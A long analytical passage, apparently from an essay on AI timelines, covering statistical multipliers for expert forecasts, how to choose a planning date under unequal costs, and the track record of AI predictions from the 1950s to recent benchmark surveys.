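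A forecast built from stages can need a larger multiplier. Bernhardsson simulated three independent tasks, each with a median duration of one week and σ = 1. The median total was about four weeks, or 1.3 times the sum of the three medians. The mode of each task is only 0.37 weeks, so the sum of the modes would have to be multiplied by 3.6 to reach the median total. A scenario that gives each stage its most likely duration will therefore tend to end too early, even if every stage is well judged.

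### Does more uncertainty mean a later date?

People often defend a later date on the grounds that experts are less certain than they sound. Whether greater uncertainty makes the date later depends on which part of the forecast stays the same when the spread grows:

| What stays the same | σ | Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of 10 years | 0.5 | 13 years | 31% | almost 0% |
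| Mode of 10 years | 1 | 27 years | 16% | 10% |
| Mode of 10 years | 1.5 | 95 years | 7% | 49% |
| Median of 27 years | 0.5 | 27 years | 2% | 0.5% |
| Median of 27 years | 1 | 27 years | 16% | 10% |
| Median of 27 years | 1.5 | 27 years | 25% | 19% |

More uncertainty moves the median much later if the mode stays at ten years. If the median stays at 27 years instead, more uncertainty widens both tails and makes arrival within ten years more likely. If the mean stays the same, the median moves earlier. Keeping the median fixed is the natural choice for someone who only thinks, "I could be wrong by a larger factor than I assumed, in either direction." Keeping the mode fixed is harder to defend, because then all the new doubt is about how late the milestone could be. At σ = 1.5, the milestone would almost certainly arrive after the single most likely year.

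In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that humility alone should lengthen a forecast. The essay is an imaginary conversation in which a character named Humbali urges Yudkowsky to move his median towards 2050, the estimate in a 2020 Open Philanthropy report. Humbali argues that because Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner, he puts more probability on each of the coming years, so his distribution has lower entropy, meaning it is less spread out. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his probability out more, which would make his median later.

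Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is even more spread out, so by Humbali's standard it should be humbler. But it implies something like 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali calls overconfident. Humbali then claims instead that a forecast with a median about thirty years away is as uncertain as a forecast can reasonably be. He thinks it's overconfident to say that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, as a later median implies, or that it probably will, as an earlier one implies. But the same argument would defend any other median equally well.

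Looking for the most uncertain forecast possible also runs into a mathematical problem. Nobody can spread probability evenly over an endless future, and even with a cut-off, two people who could both claim to have assumed nothing can get different answers by using different scales. Spreading probability evenly over the next hundred years gives a median of fifty years, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the wait, from one year to a hundred, gives a median of ten.

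Several readers objected to the essay's tone, and Matthew Barnett commented that Yudkowsky seemed to be attacking a straw man. A better argument exists for the same conclusion. A forecaster who doubts her method should assign some probability to its being worthless, and she needs a fallback forecast for that case. Suppose her method gives a median of ten years with σ = 0.5, she gives it an 80% chance of being sound, and her fallback has a median of thirty years with σ = 1. Combining the two moves her median from ten years to eleven, so the justified multiplier for the median in this example is 1.1. Her 90th percentile moves from 19 years to 33. If the fallback had a median of five years, her combined median would fall to just over nine. Doubt about a method can therefore justify a later date, but only if the forecaster has reason to think the fallback should be later.

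In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says he lengthens his forecasts slightly because he has noticed that events take longer than he intuitively estimates. He says this correction for his own past bias has nothing to do with moving towards 2050. He also says he could be wrong about timing in either direction.

In the discussion after his 2023 debate with Cotra and Erdil, Kokotajlo said that unknown unknowns should add probability to both early and late dates, because there may be unforeseen accelerants as well as obstacles. He said many people allow only for the obstacles, and called this a huge mistake. A reader who had worked on civil engineering projects and product launches replied that the surprises there had mostly been obstacles, but that in chip-making and solar power they seemed more evenly balanced. Kokotajlo attributed the excess of obstacles to the planning fallacy,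 a fault in how people forecast projects rather than a fact about the world.

In practice, forecasts often become less certain as they move later. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project explained that if new evidence makes AI look further off, the group may also become less certain, because the probability spreads over more years and because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years. A sceptic who accepts such evidence is right to expect a long tail as well as a later median, but the evidence, not the added uncertainty, is the reason to move the median.

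### Choosing a date to plan for

The best date to plan for depends on how much harm an error would do. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) lists the standard results. The median is the best single forecast if the harm is proportional to the size of the error and the same in both directions. The mean is best if the harm grows with the square of the error. The mode is best only if an exact hit is all that matters, which is rarely true of a date.

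Most people planning around AI face unequal costs. Let *a* be the cost of each year by which the milestone arrives later than planned, and *b* the cost of each year by which it arrives earlier. Now consider moving the planning date one year later. If the milestone arrives after that date, the move saves *a*. If it has already arrived, the move costs *b*. With F as the probability of arrival before the planning date, the expected saving is a(1 − F) and the expected cost is bF. It pays to keep moving the date later until the two are equal:

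a(1 − F) = bF, so F = a/(a + b)

The best date to plan for is therefore the one by which the probability of arrival is a/(a + b). This rule is decades old. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), electricity producers can use it to choose their bids, and grid operators to choose their reserves, when wind and solar output is uncertain.

Two planners can share the same forecast, with a mode of ten years and σ = 1, and still need dates about ninety years apart. A saver wants to know when an economy transformed by AI will make her savings unnecessary. If it comes a year later than she planned, she has a year without money, which she considers nine times as bad as a year of needless saving. So *a* is 9, *b* is 1, and she should plan for the 90th percentile, which is 98 years. For a team preparing safeguards, a year of advanced AI without them is nine times as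 bad as a year in which finished safeguards sit idle, so the team should plan for the 10th percentile, about 7.5 years.

The next table gives the expected cost of each plan, with one unit for a year of the cheaper mistake.

| Planning date | Cost to the saver | Cost to the safeguards team |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 338 | 40 |
| 27 years (median) | 224 | 82 |
| 98 years | 130 | 554 |

For both the saver and the safeguards team, planning for the median is much worse than planning for their own best date, but using the other's date is even worse. If the safeguards team used the saver's "cautious" 98 years, its expected loss would be 14 times as high as with its own best date.

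The saver will not live another 98 years, so the result means that she should save as though the milestone won't arrive in her lifetime. She should do so even though the forecast gives a 60% chance that it will arrive within 35 years, when she might retire. Continuing to pay into a pension is therefore poor evidence that someone doubts AI will come soon.

With σ = 1, three times the median wait is the 86th percentile. By the same rule, that safety margin is right for someone for whom a year's lateness is about six times as bad as a year's earliness. With σ = 0.5, the saver's 9:1 ratio would justify a multiplier of only 1.9. No single multiplier suits everyone, because the right one depends on both the spread and how bad lateness is relative to earliness.

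Planning dates far from the median depend on the tails of the forecast, which people judge badly. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that students gave ranges they were 98% sure would contain the time a programming task took, but only 57% of the ranges did. If AI forecasters are similarly overconfident and the true σ is 1.5, the saver's date moves later, from 98 years to 186, and the safeguards team's moves earlier, from 7.5 years to four.

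The other weakness is the assumption that costs grow steadily with each year. A disaster might do all its damage on the first day without safeguards. In that case, the team should keep moving its date a year earlier as long as the chance of arrival in that extra year, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the cost of being ready a year sooner.

### The earliest date or the whole range

If a bridge needs to carry 100 tonnes and its designer makes it strong enough for 200, the safety factor is two. The designer always errs towards more strength because a collapse is far worse than using extra steel. In an AI forecast, the safer direction to err depends on who is planning, though people who double the predicted wait sometimes appeal to engineers' use of safety factors. A team preparing safeguards gains a safety margin by planning for an earlier date.

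In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, the futurist Alexey Turchin (2021) argues that anyone responsible for a bridge needs to know the earliest time it might collapse, and that the average time is of little use. He reasons that if people prepare for AGI by its median date, there is a 50% chance it will arrive before they are ready. He therefore recommends planning for the date by which AGI has a 5 or 10% chance of arriving. Under the planning rule, these thresholds suit someone for whom early arrival is 19 or nine times as bad as late arrival, respectively. In the example forecast, they correspond to waits of about five and 7.5 years.

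When Turchin applied the 5% threshold to a poll of experts, he got 2022. The year passed without AGI, but this is only weak evidence against his method, because a 5% date should pass uneventfully 19 times out of 20. He also accepted that such early dates leave very little time to prepare. He thought hurried attempts to ban AI would probably fail and could damage slower work on making it safe. This limits how early a planning date can usefully be, because moving it so early that nothing can be done well does harm without adding protection.

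Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, people should favour work on risks that might come early. More people will work on later risks before they arrive, and each additional person adds less. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists considerations on the other side, including that a longer wait lets people gather resources and understand the problem better, so they can do more when it matters. Forethought thinks that work on preventing an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, with direct work mattering most towards the early end of that range. Even people who worry mainly about catastrophe may therefore do best to plan for a date later than the earliest possible year.

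Ord would rather not choose a single date, because well-informed people disagree so widely that a narrow forecast requires great confidence that one's peers are mistaken, and because the experts' own forecasts are broad. He forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. That is wider than the example forecast, and its right tail is longer than a lognormal's. A lognormal forecast with a 10th percentile of three years and a median of twelve would have its 90th percentile at 48 years rather than a hundred.

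Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse to pick a convenient date. He compares it to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to have an effect. He had once thought it too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he forecasts only a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A project that takes until 2038 keeps 50%, so it needs to achieve only 1.6 times as much as the book to be equally worthwhile.

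This approach suits governments, foundations and research communities, which can run many projects at once, each producing results at a different time. A foundation can fund emergency safeguards for 2029 and a doctoral programme for 2036 without contradiction. The planning rule is still needed for decisions that can't be divided, such as the year a law takes effect.

### Why a fixed multiplier drifts

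Suppose a reader settles on *k* = 3 and applies it whenever the expert repeats a forecast of 2036:

| Year of the forecast | Expert's remaining time | Tripled remaining time | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 years | 30 years | 2056 |
| 2031 | 5 years | 15 years | 2046 |
| 2036 | 0 years | 0 years | 2036 |

The passage of time alone should never move the forecast date earlier. Each year without the milestone rules out the earliest possibilities, so every percentile of the remaining distribution stays where it was or moves later. In the lognormal example, the median starts 27 years after the forecast. If ten years pass and nobody learns anything except that the milestone hasn't arrived, the median moves to year 33. After twenty such years, it is year 45. The median remaining wait is therefore 27 years at the start, 23 after ten years, and 25 after twenty.

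A heavier tail makes this stronger. *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* uses a Pareto distribution for open-ended waits. The expected total wait is then αt₀/(α − 1), where t₀ is the time already spent waiting and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, someone who has waited ten years should expect to wait ten more, and after twenty years, another twenty.

An expert who still says 2036 in 2031 has presumably seen good progress. That is a fair reason to bring the adjusted date forward, but it also undermines the multiplier. Tripling the wait in 2026 meant expecting progress at a third of the expert's pace. At that pace, five years would complete only 1.7 years of the expected work, leaving 8.3 years, and the expert in 2031 would say 2039. Tripling the remaining wait gives 25 years, so the adjusted date stays at 2056. Tripling therefore keeps giving the same date only if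 the expert's date slips by eight months every year. If it doesn't slip, the first half of the work has gone to plan, and the reader needs a new reason to expect the second half to take three times as long.

Recent forecasts have moved in the opposite direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A reader who tripled the remaining time in both forecasts would have moved their own date from around the end of 2037 to around the end of 2032, turning a change of roughly a year and a half into one of five years. Lifland and colleagues later reported that their timelines had shortened slightly again.

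One forecaster's changes over a few months can't show whether he was too slow before or is too hasty now. But someone using a multiplier of three should have expected the forecaster's date to move about two months later over that first quarter, and it moved earlier instead. A reader can make this comparison for any expert who publishes regular updates by applying the multiplier once, to a dated forecast, and writing down how fast the expert's date should move later if the multiplier is right.

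## Predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

People who multiply AI forecasts often appeal to the field's history. Its founders predicted thinking machines by about 1980, and their successors kept naming later dates. Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts, unlike forecasts for 2036. But any multiplier based on this record is distorted, because most of the forecasts concern an event that still hasn't clearly happened, and people mainly remember the ones that failed badly.

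### The ten-year forecast about chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most famous early predictions in a banquet speech on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. In the same period, a computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music of real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

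The chess prediction is the easiest of these to score. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, just under forty years after the prediction, so the realised multiplier was about 4. Deep Blue never held the championship title because computers can't compete for it, but Simon and Newell had allowed for that exclusion.

The prediction about a theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, which gives a multiplier of 3.9. But people came up with the conjecture. If the computer must find the theorem as well as prove it, the date moves to the 2020s and the multiplier rises above 6. The prediction about psychology still hasn't come true, so its multiplier is at least 6.9.

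The chess multiplier is limited evidence about human-level AI because Deep Blue played great chess without general intelligence. Some early researchers had expected the principles of great chess to turn out to be the principles of all intelligent behaviour, according to a history quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's (2016) review of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Simon and Newell did predict that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems people can, but only "in a visible future", which is too vague to score.

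### Forecasts of human-level AI

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, gave several dates for it. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he gave only the end of the century as a deadline, but by 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994, and the remaining time grew from 20 years to 24.

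Good's 1959 guess also applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on". People tend to drop this condition. If he meant a 60% chance, and meant his range to be right about two times in three, then his guess implied even odds of the machine being built by about 1989 rather than 1979, and the realised multiplier so far is 2.2 rather than 3.4.

Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date this prediction to a 1965 book, but the essay containing it first appeared in 1960. He added that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He therefore didn't expect machines to do everything more cheaply than people, so his target was easier to reach than HLMI. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the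 field, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The largest multiplier from this period rests on the worst evidence, a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The midpoint of that range gives a multiplier of at least 10. Minsky denied making the prediction and later called the quotation "made up". The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagines the robot Shakey exploring the Moon alone for months, although Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor. The table below therefore omits the quotation.

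Three later forecasts are still popular. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a date of 2010, and in 1993 Vinge said "within thirty years." Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation.

| Forecast | Date named | Multiplier so far | If human-level AI arrives in 2030 | If it arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
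| Good, 1959 | 1979 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Minsky, 1967 | 1997, if a generation is 30 years | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2023 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The table treats all these targets as human-level AI, which is an easier target than the smarter-than-human AI that Good and Vinge forecast. Moravec's entry is doubtful for another reason. Muehlhauser notes that Moravec extrapolated computing power until it matched his estimate of the brain's. Supercomputers reached that estimate before 2010, so Moravec's date was slightly too late as a hardware forecast. He was wrong about AI only if he expected human-level AI to follow soon after the hardware was sufficient.

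### Why the recent multipliers look better

Every figure in the "so far" column is a lower bound, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. Statisticians call such figures censored. The figures fall from about 4 to 0.9, but this doesn't show that forecasters improved, because a thirty-year forecast made in 1999 can't have a multiplier above 0.9 yet, however bad it was.

A reader also cannot simply average the column, because the average depends on the arrival date it is supposed to predict. The mean is 2.3 so far, but it will be 2.5 if human-level AI arrives in 2030 and 3.8 if it arrives in 2060. Applying 2.3 to a forecast of 2036 gives 2049, but if AI arrives in 2049, the average will be 3.3. The only arrival date that produces an average matching that same date is 2067. For a forecast of 2046, the same calculation gives a date nearly four centuries away, which strongly suggests that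 the method is unsound.

The eight forecasts also share a single outcome. A planner who studies eight finished dams can learn from eight separate outcomes, but the date human-level AI arrives will determine all eight multipliers. If AI turns out to have been unusually hard or easy to build, all eight will reflect that.

People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. This hardly changes the multiplier for Good's 1959 forecast, which is 3.2 if the chatbots of 2023 count as his really useful artificial brain and at least 3.4 if they don't. Turing's best-known forecast, made in 1950, was that in about fifty years a computer would fool 30% of its judges after five minutes of conversation. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy did so in 2014, though many researchers thought the pose was cheating. By 2024 chatbots could do it without such tricks. The multiplier is 1.3 or 1.5, depending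 on which counts, much lower than those of the forecasts made ten years later.

### The cluster at twenty years

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study forecasts of human-level AI using 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected these from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation now called MIRI. Many were arguments rather than forecasts, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

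The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but they most commonly put human-level AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the other 33. They concluded that the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from the rest. A common explanation for the clustering around twenty years is that such a forecast makes a researcher's work seem relevant now, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career.

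The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and pointed out that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could spot it because the data were public. By then the finding had reappeared in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Armstrong then recounted the forecasts, sorting people by what they worked on:

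| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but they contradict the claim that expertise makes no difference to forecasts. They don't show whose forecasts are more accurate.

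AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the database, without duplicates, survey summaries, or repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. AI Impacts also added a few missing forecasts, for a total of 65. The median predicted date stayed at 2030. Forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits until human-level AI. Only the six made before 1980 stood out, because all of them predicted waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. This would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

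If forecasters keep predicting for decades that human-level AI is twenty or thirty years away, that is some evidence that they ignore new information, but a sensible forecaster could make the same predictions. With the lognormal forecast used earlier, the median remaining wait was 27 years at the start and 25 after twenty years without human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 forecasts that had already failed resembled the full set, and inferred that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed forecasts are disproportionately short ones, because long ones haven't had time to fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people forecast waits of ten, twenty and thirty years, and that human-level AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2010. All the forecasts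 from 1980 have failed, along with the two shorter kinds from 1990 and the shortest from 2000. The failed forecasts have an average wait of 17 years and an average multiplier so far of 1.6, compared with 20 years and 1.2 for the full set. Collecting only failures therefore raises the multiplier even when forecasters in every decade behave identically.

### Do people date AI to their own deaths?

Wishful thinking might also produce early dates. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had plotted the years in which they expected this to be possible against the years in which they would turn seventy, and the two matched. Maes didn't keep the data. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay by Kevin Kelly in The Technium, generalised her observation into a law named after her and the journalist Joel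 Garreau, who had noticed something similar. Under this law, most favourable predictions about technology fall before the Maes-Garreau point, which is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

Kelly gathered all the forecasts of the singularity he could find. Half of them dated it before the forecaster's death, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. This is weak support for a law that most predicted dates fall just before the forecaster's death, because half is not most, and a date some time before one's hundredth birthday is much less suspicious than one just before death.

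Kelly's data were also poor. His chart listed 2004 as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction, although Bostrom had spread his probability across the whole century and beyond. It used only the early end of Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020, and it left out Turing and Good. Kelly's search was also likely to miss people who thought the singularity was more than a century away, since they have little reason to write about it.

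Armstrong and Sotala used 55 forecasts of human-level AI to test whether people predict it will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the date when the forecaster could expect to die. *AI Timeline Predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) reported a share of 16% in an earlier count that included each person only once.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked whether older people predicted shorter waits for human-level AI. If everyone expected it in the year of their own death, someone ten years older would predict a wait about ten years shorter, and the correlation between age and wait would be close to −1. The correlation was −0.017, almost zero, so a forecaster's age is no reason to adjust a forecast of human-level AI. AI Impacts allows that the law could still hold for predictions about copying minds into computers, which would save the forecaster's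 life more directly.

### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that experts' optimism about reaching human-level AI within twenty years peaked between 1956 and 1973, although they are usually said to have promised it ever since the field began. Afterwards, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early forecasts had failed so visibly. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. For 1971 to 1992, the database contains only three forecasts of human-level AI by individuals, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power.

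Even in the optimistic years, most papers on AI gave no forecast. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that didn't expect machines to do much militarily useful thinking by themselves before 1980. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection from someone who laughed at Simon's chess forecast because he "knew too much about chess". Many early sceptics thought AI was impossible. Armstrong notes that they gave no date, so they don't appear in a graph of dates.

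A 1972 survey, published in 1973, gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

The survey was taken 54 years ago, so the realised multiplier is at least 2.7 for a respondent who said 20 years, but only 1.1 so far for the median answer of 50 years. The survey offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the median respondent may have expected a shorter wait. Spreading the answers evenly over that range gives a median of 42 years and a multiplier of 1.3. A historian who quoted only the quarter of respondents with the shortest forecasts would therefore report a multiplier at least twice as high as one who quoted the typical respondent. The famous forecasts from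 1959 to 1962, with multipliers of 3.3 to 4, were selected in a similar way, because people quote them for being so wrong. A list of famous forecasts that machines would never do something would produce low multipliers in the same way.

The database also has this problem. Muehlhauser found that 46 of its 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Researchers with different contacts might have collected quite different dates.

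Selection can't explain every failure, however. To avoid picking the worst futurists himself, the programmer Dan Luu scored futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and found that all had poor records. One article credits Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the predictions it relied on and found 7%. But Armstrong and colleagues, who had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, judged the results surprisingly good, though far from Kurzweil's own assessment.

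Luu's examples include Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. The forecast's multiplier is at least 2.5, which is a fair reason to lengthen the timelines in his forecasts about medicine. His date for AI passing the Turing test hasn't changed since 1999, and some researchers think AI has already passed it, so applying the same multiplier would probably make that forecast less accurate.

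AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) roughly estimated the size of the biases. Bold, near-term predictions are more likely to be published, which probably makes recorded public statements too early by less than a decade. Asking groups that are unusually optimistic about AI makes the median about two decades earlier. These estimates are in years and date from a time when typical forecasts were decades long. Adding twenty years to a forecast of 2030 would multiply a four-year wait by six, and nothing in the old data supports a correction that large. *2025 in AI predictions*, which reviews much more recent forecasts, also warns that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive AI soon. Using a survey of similar people instead of public statements reduces this bias without any multiplier.

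## AI forecasts scored against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI before it arrives, but researchers have predicted dates for many smaller milestones, and a good number of those dates have passed. Scoring many milestones keeps one unusually early or late breakthrough from deciding the whole record. Up to 2022, some forecasts were too early and others too late. Since then, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, while many forecasts about cars and robots have predicted much faster progress than occurred.

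### A survey from 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from winning at poker to folding laundry. In 2023 Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the years to which they had given even odds with what had happened since. He found that they had dated six milestones too early and six too late. Some of the results, with the multipliers they imply:

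| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Happened | Realised multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 1.0 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 1.0 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | Not by 2023 | At least 1.3 |
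| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 | At least 1.8 |

The milestones that arrived earlier than forecast involved language, code or video, while the late ones included laundry, telephone banking and several video games. Forecasts from those years on the site Metaculus also showed no strong bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

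Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that the researchers had forecast to be four to ten years away. The multipliers for those five, actual time divided by forecast time, are between 0.03 and 0.06.

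Alexander found no late milestones in 2023, but this means little because the earliest date in the 2022 answers was 2024. The researchers did make one error that doesn't depend on when Alexander scored the forecasts: they placed three of the nine milestones three to five years in the future, though all three had already happened when Grace asked about them.

Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. Doubling the time remaining in the 2022 forecasts would have made them worse, even though a date that slips by half a year every year suggests that work is going at half the expected speed and that the remaining time should be doubled. Alexander suspects that the researchers gave numbers of years that sounded sensible, about three for easy tasks, five to ten for middling ones and fifty for hard ones, regardless of when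 Grace asked.

He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order. Multiplying every predicted wait by the same factor doesn't change the order, so it can't correct this error.

### Scores on a fixed date

Forecasts of where AI will stand on a given date are easier to score fairly, because they can all be checked at the same time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament of this kind with 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated how fast AI would progress, with language models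 doing much better than they expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress most.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, how AI would be performing at the end of the year. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, or not at all, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Dividing the gain they expected by the actual gain turns a forecast into a timeline multiplier. They expected the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from professional competitions, to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. That gives a multiplier of about 0.6, meaning that at a steady pace the expected gain took about 0.6 of the year.

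| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
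| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.7 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 7 to 9 |

The revenue multiplier compares growth rates, because revenue tends to grow by a percentage rather than a fixed sum. The figures are sensitive to the starting point. OpenAI's o3 raised the best SWE-Bench score to 72% while people were still answering the survey, and the multiplier is 1.8 when measured from that score. The last row is the least precise, because it is based on changes of a fraction of a percentage point, but the direction is clear. Some respondents had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to alarm the public within the year.

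The typical multiplier on these benchmarks is a little below 1. People who followed AI closely and expected it to move fast made good one-year forecasts, and doubling their predicted waits would not have improved those forecasts. Epoch AI found the revenue result more striking. These forecasters were perhaps more optimistic about AI's near future than any other group, yet they expected little more than half the revenue that arrived.

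A broader panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), did worse. It regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the great majority of its forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. One question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Progress expected to take about five years took a few months, a multiplier below 0.1.

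### The forecasts about mathematics

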